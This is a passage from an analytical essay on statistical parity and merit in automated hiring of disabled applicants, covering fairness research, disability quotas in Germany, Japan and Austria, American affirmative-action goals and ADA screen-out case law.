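Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.8, a disabled applicant's expected ability is 0.1 standard deviations below that of a non-disabled applicant with the same score. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Wang and colleagues found that language models judge job candidates in a way consistent with it, and write that it remains open whether the models' beliefs about groups are accurate.

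Most people who defend merit would not accept this, even if the beliefs were accurate. They want employers to judge applicants by what each has shown they can do. They are therefore already willing to give up some predictive accuracy for fairness, so the loss of accuracy can't by itself be a decisive objection to parity.

### The same gap with two causes

Suppose the test scores of Trewin's 950 non-disabled applicants follow a bell curve, and the scores of the 50 disabled applicants follow the same curve, shifted down by half a standard deviation. The employer sets a cut-off that 2% of the non-disabled applicants clear, which is about 2.05 standard deviations above their average and 2.55 above the disabled applicants' average. Only about 0.5% of the disabled applicants clear it. This is an average of 0.27 people out of 50, compared with 1 if they also passed at a rate of 2%, so most shortlists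 would include no disabled applicant.

To meet parity, the employer has to lower the cut-off for disabled applicants by half a standard deviation. This gives the same numbers whatever caused the gap:

| Average per vacancy | If the inaccessible test caused the gap | If the gap is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled applicants whose scores clear the ordinary cut-off | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Disabled applicants whose ability meets the ordinary standard | 1 | 0.27 |
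| Disabled applicants selected under parity | 1 | 1 |

If the test took half a standard deviation off each disabled applicant's score, the lower cut-off corrects for this, and the employer interviews exactly the people it would have interviewed with an accessible test. If the gap is genuine, the employer interviews disabled applicants who are less able than some of the people it turns away. Parity therefore restores selection by merit in the first case and weakens it in the second. In both cases the ratio of selection rates is about 0.27 before the cut-off is lowered and 1 afterwards, so no calculation on the selection rates can distinguish them.

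Parity does the employer little harm in the genuine case. If the employer filled all 20 places by ability alone, it would interview about 0.28 disabled applicants per vacancy, so parity replaces about 0.72 non-disabled applicants per vacancy. The disabled applicants who take their places are on average about 0.3 standard deviations less able than the people they replace. This lowers the average ability of the whole shortlist by about 0.01 standard deviations, far too little to notice. But over ten vacancies, about seven non-disabled applicants lose interviews that they would otherwise have had.

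If the test caused the gap and the employer does nothing, the same number of people lose out, but in this case they are disabled. Over ten vacancies, about seven disabled applicants miss out on an interview, and they are on average about 0.2 standard deviations more able than the people interviewed in their place.

The gap may also have both causes. If half of it is genuine, an employer choosing purely on ability would interview about 0.53 disabled applicants per vacancy. Ignoring the problem would lead to too few interviews (0.27), and parity would lead to too many (1).

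Lowering the cut-off restores selection on merit only if the test penalizes all 50 equally. Suppose it takes five standard deviations off the scores of the five assistive technology users and nothing off the other 45. The average for the 50 is still half a standard deviation too low. But with the lower cut-off, the employer will interview about 2.7 of the 45, three times their fair share, and none of the five.

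An employer cannot learn from selection rates alone whether a gap comes from the test. It can retest people with an accessible version and see whether the gap shrinks. Over a longer period, it can check whether disabled employees do better at work than their scores predicted, though most employers will hire too few disabled people to tell. If the test caused the gap, switching to the accessible version is better than correcting the scores, because the new scores will not need correcting.

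### How the number of places changes the cost

The perfect predictor argument assumes that the decision-maker can accept everyone who qualifies. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) points out that much of the earlier work on fairness makes the same assumption, while in real selection problems a qualified applicant may miss out because there are too few places. Whether parity forces an employer to choose someone unqualified depends largely on whether places are limited.

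Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants can do the job with any accommodation they are due, including 10 of the 50 disabled applicants. That is 20% of the disabled applicants and about 31% of the others, so there is a genuine difference. Parity requires 5% of the places to go to disabled applicants:

| Places | Disabled people needed for parity | Qualified disabled applicants | Unqualified people parity forces the employer to choose |
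|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 240 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 300 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 places, the employer must hire one disabled person and has ten disabled applicants who can do the job. With 300 places, it must hire 15, so it has to take five who can't do the job and reject five of the 290 non-disabled applicants who can.

A perfect selector with 300 places would choose the 10 qualified disabled applicants and the 290 qualified non-disabled applicants. The ratio of its selection rates would be 0.66, so it would fail the four-fifths rule despite making no mistakes. This is Hardt's objection applied to hiring. The objection holds even with the tolerance that the four-fifths rule allows, because the rule would still require selecting 13 disabled people, three of them unqualified.

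Trewin's shortlist is much closer to the top of the table, as are most competitive jobs. For these jobs, parity doesn't make employers choose people who can't do the work unless hardly any disabled applicants can do it. Critics can fairly reply that employers want the best person and not merely a qualified one, but the example of the half standard deviation shows that the loss is likely to be small. The loss is also at the interview stage, and an employer that interviews one slightly weaker candidate in 20 can still hire the strongest.

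Parity leads to a greater loss of merit when an organisation accepts nearly everyone who meets a standard, such as a lender or an employer with a severe labour shortage. People selected to achieve parity may not benefit if they can't do the work. In the fire service, selecting them would be dangerous for them and for others.

### Foulds and Pan's reply to Hardt

Foulds and Pan agree that strict parity usually makes a system less accurate, and say this is deliberate. A model is accurate if it matches the outcomes in its data. If those outcomes came from unfair treatment, a perfectly accurate model would repeat the unfairness.

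They give the example of a computer program that St George's, a London medical school, used from the late 1970s to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's. This made it less likely to offer interviews to women and people from racial minorities, because the panel had been less likely to do so. The program predicted the panel's decisions well, which is different from predicting who would make a good doctor. Hardt's perfect predictor avoids this problem only because Hardt stipulates that it predicts the thing that matters, and employers rarely have the data to build such a predictor.

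Foulds and Pan also argue that parity can be meritocratic. Removing a disparity makes selection more meritocratic if the disparity is unfair and less so if it is legitimate. These two cases correspond to the two columns of the table in the half-standard-deviation example. Since the cause of a disparity is often unknown, they ask what an employer should assume in the meantime.

They think an employer that is unsure whether a disparity is unjust should lean towards parity. Correcting a legitimate disparity harms the group that is better off and better able to bear it, while leaving an unjust one alone harms the group that is already worse off. They think merit suffers equally either way, so an employer should correct a disparity if the chance that it is unjust is at least 50%, provided there is no evidence of a legitimate cause and the system's performance does not suffer much.

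In the example, this is roughly right about merit. Both mistakes deny the same number of people an interview, but wrongly imposing parity loses about 0.3 standard deviations of ability for each of them, while wrongly doing nothing loses about 0.2. On merit alone, parity is the better choice only if the chance that the test is to blame is above about 59%. The claim about who can bear the harm holds up well. If the difference in ability is genuine, parity lowers each non-disabled applicant's chance of an interview from about 2.08% to 2%. If the test is inaccessible, doing nothing lowers each disabled applicant's chance from 2% to less than 0.6%.

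Courts already place the burden in a similar way. In the United States, Foulds and Pan note, an employer has to justify a procedure that has an unequal effect by race or sex, but never has to justify equal results. Binns and Kirkham cite *Essop v Home Office*, a 2017 British Supreme Court judgment under which claimants must show that a rule puts their group at a disadvantage but need not explain why. The employer can then defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Both approaches are milder than imposing parity, because an employer with unequal results can still win by justifying its procedure.

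Some of Foulds and Pan's practical advice fits hiring badly. To limit the damage from parity, they suggest letting the model's accuracy fall to no less than 95% of its original level. Accuracy is too blunt a measure for this when an employer rejects almost everyone. If a perfect system had to fill 300 places at parity, it would wrongly accept five people and wrongly reject five, but would still judge 99% of the 1,000 applicants correctly. Foulds and Pan also list legal protection among the benefits of parity and count the ADA among the laws that use the four-fifths rule, although that rule does not cover disability.

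Their guidelines for choosing a test are more useful. They recommend against parity where there are known, legitimate differences in ability, and consider it a good candidate where the differences are probably unfair. This gives sensible answers for the fire service's stair test and for a timed online test that works badly with screen readers. It also requires an employer to decide job by job, and sometimes test by test, rather than once for all disabled applicants.

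Other researchers have also defended parity. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and of Hardt and colleagues and found the case against parity "rather weak". Hardt himself now seems less critical of it. His chapter with Barocas and Narayanan considers the objection that equal outcomes ignore differences in ability and ambition, and concludes that it "loses much of its force" against parity. A defender of parity can argue that these individual differences average out between large groups. This is less convincing for disability, because some impairments reduce people's ability to do some jobs, and those people may not have another strength in the same job that makes up for it.

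### Differences that past injustice caused

Genuine differences between groups have so far counted against parity, but some of them result from earlier injustice against disabled people. A blind student whose school had no Braille or electronic textbooks may leave with worse grades and less knowledge. An employer that later tests this student fairly will get a low but accurate score.

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, argue that the choice of test depends on what, if anything, justifies giving some people better chances than others. If nothing does, everyone deserves the same chance and parity is the right condition. If something does, such as merit or need, the comparison should be between people who are equal in that respect. Most people think merit justifies unequal chances of a job, so a defender of parity in hiring needs a reason to set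 aside the measured differences in merit. Past injustice is the obvious candidate.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) examine this reason in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They distinguish the potential a person is born with, the abilities the person develops, and an employer's measurements of those abilities. "Life's bias" can create differences between groups as potential develops into abilities, as with the missing textbooks, and "measurement bias" can create them when the employer measures those abilities, as in the memory game.

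An earlier paper by Friedler and colleagues implied that an employer should use parity if, and only if, groups are equally able and the measurements are biased. Under this rule, the blind student has no claim, because the student really does know less. Hertweck and colleagues consider a natural extension, that people should not be disadvantaged by things they aren't responsible for, such as an inaccessible test or their school's textbooks. Under the extended rule, an employer should use parity if, and only if, the groups were born with equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has since caused a difference between them.

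They then reject this rule too, using two counterexamples. In one, a painful congenital disease is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A treatment before birth cures the disease but causes migraines. A perfect predictor would choose more people from the mistreated group for treatment. This violates parity because of past injustice, but nobody could reasonably complain, since everyone who needs the treatment gets it and nobody else would want it. So past injustice is not always a reason for parity.

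In the other example, a rescue service sends drones to flood victims. One group mostly lives in a dense city, where each drone is more likely to save someone, and the other mostly lives in the suburbs. Maximizing the number of lives saved would give people in the city perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think the service should even out the chances, at least partly, although the suburban group has suffered no injustice. So past injustice is not always necessary to justify parity either. They admit that this example is less secure.

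Neither example fully applies to a shortlist. The disease example depends on the rejected people not wanting what the others get, while nearly all of Trewin's 980 rejected applicants wanted an interview. The flood example depends on everyone needing rescue equally, and employers don't usually give out jobs according to need. But the examples weaken the general rule, and this matters particularly for disability. The rule assumes that the groups were born with equal potential, and some people are born with impairments that limit what they can do. If equal potential were necessary, these people could never have a claim to parity.

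Political philosophers disagree about whether disadvantages that come from an impairment, and not from mistreatment, are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when the people affected are not responsible for them, which covers most such disadvantages. John Rawls accepted inequalities that come from natural endowments, provided that they do not reflect social class at birth and that institutions work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. The two views could therefore lead to different conclusions about a person with a congenital impairment whom nobody has mistreated.

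Barocas and colleagues ask how much past injustice an employer has to make up for. On what they call the narrow view of equal opportunity, an employer's only duty is to treat people alike if they are alike now. On the broad view, society should arrange schools and other institutions so that equally talented people have equal prospects, and taxpayers bear the cost. On the middle view, the decision-maker bears some of the burden and should partly discount differences that come from past injustice.

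The middle view has limits. It would be odd to expect a bank to lend to someone who can't repay, even if past injustice is the reason. The view is more reasonable in employment when the employer could teach the missing qualification. If the blind applicant doesn't know one software package because no accessible course was available, the employer could discount the gap and provide training. But the employer might not recover the cost, since the employee may leave, and the applicant it passes over may ask why they should lose out because of what a school did years ago.

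Parity is a crude way of making up for the past, because it takes no account of who suffered the injustice. Foulds and Pan cite an image from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson, in which a runner with shackled legs falls forty yards behind, and removing the shackles halfway through the race does not make it fair. But Trewin's 50 disabled applicants have not all been held back equally. Someone who became blind at 50 after a full career and someone who went through school without accessible textbooks both count as disabled, and a single reserved place would probably go to the person with the career.

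### Whose idea of merit

A more radical reply to the merit argument is that employers have defined merit around non-disabled workers, so disabled applicants look less qualified even when a test measures exactly what the employer wants.

Barocas and colleagues give this reply some support. On the account they describe, merit consists of whatever qualities help an institution achieve its goals, rather than being a fixed property of a person, and those goals can be anything. If an employer wants people who will accept a low salary, the "best" applicants might be the ones with the least bargaining power. By the same reasoning, if the employer's goal is the lowest cost, an applicant who needs an interpreter or extra leave for treatment is a worse choice by definition, even if their work is excellent. Wang and colleagues cite research that attributes the ADA's disappointing effects on disabled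 workers' employment and pay partly to employers expecting accommodations to make these workers more expensive to hire.

Barocas and colleagues contrast merit with desert, which is what someone has earned. Their example is a woman who may take leave to start a family. Other applicants may be cheaper to employ, but she has made the same effort to acquire the skills and deserves the same chance. The argument also applies to an accountant who needs time off for dialysis. It supports judging people by their ability with accommodations provided, which is what merit means here, without comparing the cost of those accommodations.

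Employers' methods of identifying good workers can also build in assumptions about disability. The EEOC guidance notes that some personality tests look for people who resemble the company's most successful employees, most of whom probably work under conditions typical for that employer. If few of those employees are disabled, the test favors habits that suit a non-disabled person in an ordinary office. Another employee might get the same results by working differently, but the test has no examples of this.

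Job descriptions can have the same fault. An employer might require a driving licence for a job that involves visiting clients, even though a taxi would do. Applicants who can't drive because of epilepsy or poor sight would then count as unqualified, and a careful comparison of "qualified" people would leave them out.

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, connects this to a dispute in philosophy. Rawls measured how well off people are by the resources they have, such as income, rights and opportunities. The economist Amartya Sen objected in a 1979 lecture that people need different amounts of these to live equally well. For example, someone who must pay for a wheelchair and accessible transport has less left for other needs than someone with the same income who doesn't. Sen proposed measuring capabilities instead, meaning what people are actually able to do. Lundgard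 adds that Rawls began from an ideal society whose citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", and argues that fairness research based on Rawls's approach inherits its bias against disabled people.

This criticism applies to parity as much as to merit. Parity divides a resource, here places on a shortlist, in equal proportions. If the interview is up a flight of stairs, a place on the list is no use to a wheelchair user. An employer could have perfect parity in its invitations and still give disabled applicants a worse chance of the job. Lundgard recommends choosing what to measure through a democratic process that includes the people affected. This is slower than applying a formula but more likely to reveal barriers such as the stairs.

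The radical reply gives a convincing reason to examine each requirement of a job, but a much weaker reason to abandon merit altogether. The fire service could probably change its written test and shift patterns at little cost, and it should. But its firefighters would still need to be able to carry an unconscious person down from the third floor. An applicant who can't do this would be a poor choice under any definition of merit that a fire service could reasonably adopt, and parity would not give the service a better way to decide.

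## Disability quotas and hiring targets

Many governments require employers to have a minimum share of disabled people on their staff. These quotas are the closest thing in law to statistical parity, but like the former 7% goal for US contractors, they set a share of the workforce rather than the rates at which an employer selects applicants.

An employer can therefore meet a quota while failing statistical parity, or the reverse. Suppose Trewin's employer has 1,000 staff and a 5% quota. If it already employs 50 disabled people, it meets the quota even if its software rejects every disabled applicant. If it employs only 30, it can select disabled and non-disabled applicants at equal rates and still be 20 people short. Say a tenth of the staff leave each year and 5% of applicants for the vacant posts are disabled. Hiring at parity then closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year, and after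 ten years the employer is still about seven people short.

That calculation assumes that disabled staff stay as long as everyone else. In the US federal government, they leave at about three times the rate of other employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring of Persons with Disabilities*. With that difference, an employer that hired at exact parity from the same applicants would end up with a workforce about 1.7% disabled. A quota gives an employer a reason to keep disabled staff as well as hire them.

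Quotas are often well below the disabled share of the population. About 9% of people in Germany are officially severely disabled and the quota is 5%, though many of those people are past working age. Japan bases its quota on the disabled share of people who have or want regular work. That share is closer to what parity would produce in the long run, if disabled people applied for the same jobs as others and stayed as long.

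### Germany, Japan and Austria

Three countries with long-standing quotas charge employers a levy for falling short:

| Country | Share required | Smallest employer covered | Monthly levy per missing worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5% | 20 jobs | €155 to €815, rising with the shortfall |
| Japan | 2.7% | 37.5 staff | ¥50,000, only for employers with more than 100 staff |
| Austria | 4% (one for every 25 other staff) | 25 staff | €335 to €499 in 2025, rising with the size of the firm |

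In Germany, the quota covers people with a "degree of disability" of at least 50 on an official scale up to 100. People at 30 or 40 can apply for the same status if they would otherwise struggle to get or keep a job. LVR's *Die Ausgleichsabgabe* (2024), a fact sheet from a regional authority in the Rhineland, says the levy is meant to push employers to hire disabled people and to share the extra costs of those who do.

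Germany charges its lowest levy rate to employers whose workforce is at least 3% severely disabled, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026), the federal employment agency. An employer with 1,000 jobs would pay €37,200 a year if it had 30 severely disabled staff and €489,000 if it had none. Paying does not end the legal duty to employ severely disabled people, but many employers treat it as an alternative. The DGB, Germany's trade union federation, complains in *Zunehmende Arbeitslosigkeit trifft schwerbehinderte Menschen besonders hart* (2026) that employers often ignore the duty, and about a quarter of those covered employ no severely disabled person. It puts unemployment among severely disabled people at 12%.

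Japan raised its quota from 2.5% to 2.7% in July 2026. The quota applies to employers with at least 37.5 staff, a number that includes a half because a part-time worker usually counts as half. An employer with 300 staff needs eight disabled workers, since the law rounds 8.1 down. The labour ministry lets some industries leave part of their workforce out of the calculation, such as 10% in construction and 20% in railways and medical care. Money Forward (2025), a Japanese business software company, explains that employers with more than 100 staff receive ¥29,000 a month for each disabled worker above the quota. This money comes from employers below the quota.

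Before the July increase, the ministry reported an average of 2.41%, just under the quota at the time, but 46% of firms met the quota. The average can be close to the quota while most firms fall short because large employers tend to do better and many small ones have no disabled staff.

### What remains of the American goals

The United States has no general disability quota. It had a 7% goal for federal contractors, and it still has goals for federal agencies of 12% for employees with disabilities and 2% for those with certain severe disabilities.

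The 7% goal for contractors, set in 2013, applied to firms with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more. Each year, these firms had to compare the share of disabled workers in each job group with the goal. A firm that fell short had to look for barriers and try to remove them. Missing the goal was not a violation, so the target worked as a way to detect possible barriers.

The Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026), published in August and effective in September, removed the goal. It also removed the duty to invite applicants and staff to identify themselves as disabled and to keep figures on disabled applicants and hires. The department's main argument is that inviting someone to disclose a disability is a way of asking about it, which the ADA forbids before a job offer, whatever the purpose. A federal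 appeals court upheld the 2013 rule in 2014 by deferring to the agency's reading of the law, but the Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference.

The department also argued that the goal could push contractors into using quotas, which the old regulations expressly banned. It offered little evidence for this beyond comments from people who agreed and more than 75 violations since 2020 by contractors that skipped the yearly comparison or the follow-up. Those violations don't show that any contractor used a quota.

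Contractors still may not discriminate, and the larger ones must still run outreach programmes and review whether these work, but they no longer have to count anyone. The department suggests measures that need no disability data, such as making online tests work with screen readers. That would help Trewin's five applicants more directly than the 7% goal did, but the department does not specifically require it, and few people are likely to check. In October, *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that a watchdog had found no plans to restart routine audits.

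Federal contractors may still ask about disability if they believe they have a lawful basis, but doing so is riskier than before. The EEOC's published guidance allows these questions where Section 503, the disability law for federal contractors, requires them, and the Department of Labor no longer thinks it does.

The agency goals have lasted longer. The EEOC's *Affirmative Action for Individuals with Disabilities in Federal Employment* (2017) requires agencies to take steps to employ more disabled people. The goals are 12% of staff for all disabled people and 2% for people with "targeted" disabilities, which are mostly severe conditions such as blindness, deafness and paralysis. Both goals apply separately to lower and higher pay grades, so an agency can't meet them by filling junior posts alone.

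The National Council on Disability's *Affirmative Action Plan* for the 2026 financial year still measures the agency against both figures. In August 2026 the EEOC proposed changes to how federal employees bring discrimination complaints, and its announcement mentions no change to the goals.

Federal Times' *Majority of federal departments fail to achieve disability hiring goal* (2022) describes an analysis of 15 departments from 2014 to 2018, in which eight missed the 12% figure for hiring and nine missed the 2% figure. Most of those years came before the goals were binding, so the result is better read as a baseline than as evidence of whether the goals worked.

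### Counting severe disability separately

A single quota has the same weakness as an aggregate test, since an employer can fill it without employing anyone from a particular sub-group. Some schemes try to prevent this by counting certain workers more than once. In Japan, someone with a severe physical or intellectual disability who works at least 30 hours a week counts as two people. Austria counts blind workers and wheelchair users twice. In Germany, the employment agency can let a worker who is especially hard to place count as up to three.

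Double counting encourages employers to hire severely disabled people but doesn't require it. The Japanese employer with 300 staff can meet its quota with eight mildly disabled workers or four severely disabled ones. If it chooses the four, severely disabled people gain, but only 1.3% of its staff are disabled. The ministry's figure of about 705,000 disabled workers in private firms uses the same weighting, so it isn't the number of people employed.

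A separate target for certain disabilities, like the American 2%, is stricter than an overall target alone. Suppose an agency has exactly 12% disabled staff, including 2% with targeted disabilities. If it lost everyone in the second group, its overall figure would fall only to 10%, which is 83% of the goal and would pass a four-fifths test. The separate target makes the loss obvious. But the 2% target can hide similar gaps, because an agency could meet it with deaf employees and have nobody who uses a screen reader.

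Both approaches depend on a definition of severe disability, which is usually medical. The city of Atsugi, near Tokyo, explains that a physical disability is severe if it falls in the top two of Japan's grades, or if a person has two or more impairments in the third. Total loss of speech is in the third grade, so a person with no other impairment counts once. Software that scores spoken answers in a video interview might give that person a score of zero, while a blind applicant might count double and pass the same interview easily. The grades are a reasonable guide to how hard someone finds life in general, but a poor predictor of which hiring tools will reject them.

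Individual decisions, which Germany uses for multiple counting, suit people's circumstances better but require an application for each worker. The American approach needs a form on which staff state their type of disability, which reveals more than a yes or no, and it produces a lot of paperwork. The National Council on Disability is a very small agency whose directors do the hiring themselves, yet its plan answers separate questions about the two groups for hires, promotions, awards and departures. In an office of 20 people, one employee is 5% of the staff, so most of those percentages mean little.

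### Whether quotas create jobs

The most convincing estimate comes from Austria, where a firm with 25 non-disabled workers must employ a disabled person or pay a levy, while a firm with 24 owes nothing. In *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand for Disabled Workers?* (2013), Rafael Lalive, Jean-Philippe Wuellrich and Josef Zweimüller compared firms just above and below this threshold. These firms should otherwise be much alike, so a jump in disabled employment at 25 is probably due to the levy.

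They found that firms with 25 non-disabled workers employed about 0.04 more disabled workers than they would have without the levy, an increase of 12%. This amounts to one extra job for every 25 such firms. Some firms kept their non-disabled staff at 24 to avoid the duty, which could bias the estimate because firms that stay below the threshold may be the least willing to hire disabled people. The researchers calculated how large this bias could be, and the effect stayed positive even under the least favorable assumption.

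The response was stronger in low-wage firms, where a fixed levy is large compared with the cost of employing someone, and it grew when the government raised the levy. Employers seem to treat the quota largely as a charge for not hiring disabled workers, and at the Austrian rate most of those without a disabled worker paid it.

Evidence from France is less favorable. A 1987 law requires employers with at least 20 staff to meet a quota for disabled workers, now 6%, or pay a contribution. *An evaluation of the 1987 French Disabled Workers Act* (Thomas Barnay, Emmanuel Duguet and colleagues, 2019) compared the employment of disabled and other people before and after the law. Disabled people's employment afterward was lower than this comparison predicted. The researchers think firms found it easier to pay the contribution than to hire disabled people.

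The two results don't directly contradict each other. The Austrian study measures a levy's effect on firms of one size, so it would miss any effect the law has on all firms. The French study covers the whole period of change, but it assumes that the two groups' employment would otherwise have moved in parallel. If the French economy was becoming harder for people in poor health for other reasons, the study would wrongly attribute that effect to the law. The Austrian design is stronger for the narrower question of whether levies affect hiring at all.

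Enforcement seems to matter too. Brazil requires firms with at least 100 employees to fill between 2% and 5% of jobs with disabled people, but for years it did little to enforce the rule. *The Labor Market Effects of Disability Hiring Quotas* (Szerman, 2022) compares local labor markets that were more and less exposed when the government tightened enforcement. Disabled people's employment and earnings rose more in the more exposed ones, with no sign of losses for other workers.

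### Who fills the places

The number of disabled staff can rise without anyone new being hired. If an office worker with a long-standing back condition gains official recognition as disabled, the employer's count goes up by one. The worker may also gain protection or equipment that they should have had years earlier, but their recognition does not help disabled people who are looking for work.

In 2018 the Japanese government admitted that most of its ministries and agencies had counted staff who did not qualify toward their disability quotas, while it was enforcing the quota on private firms. Removing these staff, about 3,460 people, cut the official disability employment rate for these bodies from 2.49% to 1.19%.

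Employers can also meet a quota with real jobs that have little to do with their business. In Japan, some companies rent out farm plots to client firms and find disabled workers for them. The client firms employ the workers and count them towards the quota, while the workers grow vegetables far from the firms' offices. A labour ministry study group covered this "disability employment business" in its February 2026 report, as part of a wider discussion of the quality of disabled people's jobs.

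Evidence that employers favor people with milder impairments is mostly indirect. They have a clear incentive to do so, because everyone certified as disabled counts equally toward the quota or target unless the scheme counts some workers twice. An employer that wants to comply at the lowest cost will look for people who need the fewest accommodations. The federal departments' figures support this only weakly, because nearly as many departments missed the general goal as missed the targeted one.

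### Productivity and profits

In *Economic consequences of employment quota system for disabled people*, Yuko Mori and Norihito Sakamoto (2018) used a size threshold in the Japanese levy in much the same way as the Austrian study. They found that the levy raised the employment of disabled people in manufacturing firms and did not clearly lower profit rates.

This is mildly reassuring, but profits are an indirect measure of how well people work, and quotas change very few jobs. The Austrian effect of 0.04 workers is less than 0.2% of a firm with 25 staff. Even if each extra worker produced only half as much as a colleague, the firm's output would fall by less than 0.1%, too little to detect amid a small business's normal fluctuations. The studies therefore give employers little reason to fear quotas at their present size, but they can't show whether the people hired under them are as productive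 as those they replace.

### Applying the results to an automated shortlist

None of these studies measures selection rates. Employment of disabled people at an Austrian firm can rise because the firm picks disabled applicants more often, because more of them apply, or because it keeps staff who become disabled. An auditor therefore can't convert the 12% increase into a ratio to compare with four-fifths.

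The strength of employers' response to a levy also doesn't predict the effect of parity in hiring software. An employer facing a levy can choose to pay it, but if a developer builds parity into the software, the system will produce roughly equal selection rates even if the employer would have paid to avoid them. Interviews cost little, so an employer that would rather pay €155 a month than hire a severely disabled person could still meet parity on its shortlists and never make an offer.

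Experience with quotas is more useful as a guide to who benefits. When a quota counts only the total number of disabled employees, employers can meet it with the disabled people who are easiest to recruit or certify. A parity constraint on Trewin's system would automatically meet its target in the same way and still leave out the five people whom the test slowed down. Counting those five twice would help them only if the system could identify them and the extra credit outweighed the penalty for slow answers.

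## How disability law looks at the individual

Discrimination law can decide a disabled person's case without counting anyone else, whereas quotas and parity depend on counting people. One of the five assistive technology users in Trewin's example could therefore win a claim against an employer that selected disabled and non-disabled applicants at the same rate.

### The American screen-out rule

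The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids employers to use a test or other selection criterion that screens out, or is likely to screen out, a group of disabled people or even one "individual with a disability", unless the employer can justify using it. A criterion screens someone out if they lose an opportunity because a disability lowered their result, whether or not the employer intended it.

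Suppose a blind applicant in Trewin's example has the tenth-best knowledge of the field but ranks sixtieth because of slow answers. A claim would go roughly like this:

1. The applicant identifies the criterion, which is the use of response times in the score.
2. The applicant shows that a disability lowered the result, because the test worked badly with a screen reader.
3. The applicant shows that this cost them an opportunity. Without the timing, they would have had an interview.
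4. The applicant shows that they can do the essential functions of the job, with any accommodation they are due.
5. The employer can still win by showing that the criterion is "job related and consistent with business necessity" and that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem.

Most employers would find it hard to justify the test's time limit, since few jobs depend on answering test questions quickly. An employer hiring emergency dispatchers could justify it more easily, but would still have to consider whether a blind dispatcher with suitable equipment could work fast enough. UPS once required drivers of all its delivery vans to pass a hearing test that federal law demanded only for heavier vehicles. In *Bates v. United Parcel Service* (2007), a federal appeals court held that UPS had to prove the test was necessary for the lighter vans too, and left the trial court to decide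 whether it had done so.

The employer's duty to accommodate can solve the problem before anyone loses an interview. Under 2022 EEOC guidance, an applicant who tells the employer that a medical condition makes a test difficult has requested an accommodation, even without using that term. The employer may ask for medical documents, but must then offer an accessible or more accurate test unless this would involve significant difficulty or expense. For example, someone who can't easily use a keyboard might answer aloud. Telling the company that runs the test also counts as a request, and the employer is probably responsible if that company ignores it.

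Applicants must show a lost opportunity to win a screen-out claim, which limits who can win. Over 20 vacancies like Trewin's, the test holds back all 100 applications from technology users, but only about two of them would have led to an interview under fair scoring. The people who submitted the other 98 would struggle to show that the timing screened them out, though they could still object if the employer had refused them an accommodation.

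### Winning a claim when the selection rates are equal

Suppose the system shortlists 19 non-disabled people and one wheelchair user, so parity holds exactly. The blind applicant's claim is as strong as before, because the wheelchair user's success doesn't affect whether the timing was unfair to the blind applicant. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* makes the same point with the example of a state transport agency, which could design its hiring software to be fair to blind applicants and still break the law if the software discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

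*Stutts v. Freeman* (1983) shows how such a claim works in court. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, rejected Stutts, a worker with dyslexia, for training as a heavy equipment operator because of a low score on a written aptitude test. Doctors who tested Stutts by other means found above-average intelligence and a good aptitude for the work. An appeals court reversed a ruling in the Authority's favour because the test could not fairly measure Stutts's ability and the Authority had not found another way to do so. The decision didn't depend on how other people with dyslexia had scored. Stutts sued under an older law for federal bodies, on which Congress later modelled much of the ADA.

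American courts disagree about whether a disabled person needs statistics to claim disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group. In *Gonzales v. City of New Braunfels* (1999), the appeals court for Texas and two neighbouring states accepted that a police officer with diabetes could rely on the practice's effect on one person, though the officer lost for other reasons. The appeals court for the western states was stricter in *Lopez v. Pacific Maritime Association* (2011). The association, which hires dockworkers, permanently rejected anyone who had failed its drug test. Lopez had failed it while addicted and had since recovered, but lost partly for lack of evidence that the rule excluded a disproportionate number of recovered addicts.

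In *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), the Supreme Court confirmed that disabled people can bring disparate-impact claims but did not settle what evidence they need. The EEOC said in its 1992 manual on the ADA that statistical comparisons are unnecessary, because figures for people with a particular disability often don't exist.

Part of the disagreement may come from how lawyers frame a claim, because the ADA also has a more general ban on practices with a discriminatory effect, and that ban does not mention "an individual". The wording of the screen-out rule fits the Texas court's view better. A court that insisted on statistics would usually end the five technology users' case, since at least 149 such people must apply before even total exclusion becomes statistically significant.

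### Connecticut v. Teal

Even in race discrimination law, where group figures matter most, a good overall result doesn't excuse a discriminatory step along the way. The Supreme Court established this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam. Four Black employees who had already been doing the job on a provisional basis failed it and sued. Before the trial, the agency chose whom to promote from those who had passed, and it chose a relatively large number of Black candidates:

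| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that the final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence, but the Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the law protects individual employees, so promoting other Black candidates did not make up for denying these four an equal chance. Federal agencies usually don't examine the separate steps when the overall figures are good. After *Teal*, that practice is only a policy about which employers to pursue, and it doesn't protect an employer from a lawsuit by someone who failed the exam.

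Justice Powell objected in dissent that the majority had confused two kinds of claim. He argued that disparate impact is about how a group fares, and this group had fared well. He also feared that employers would drop their tests or hire by quota at every stage.

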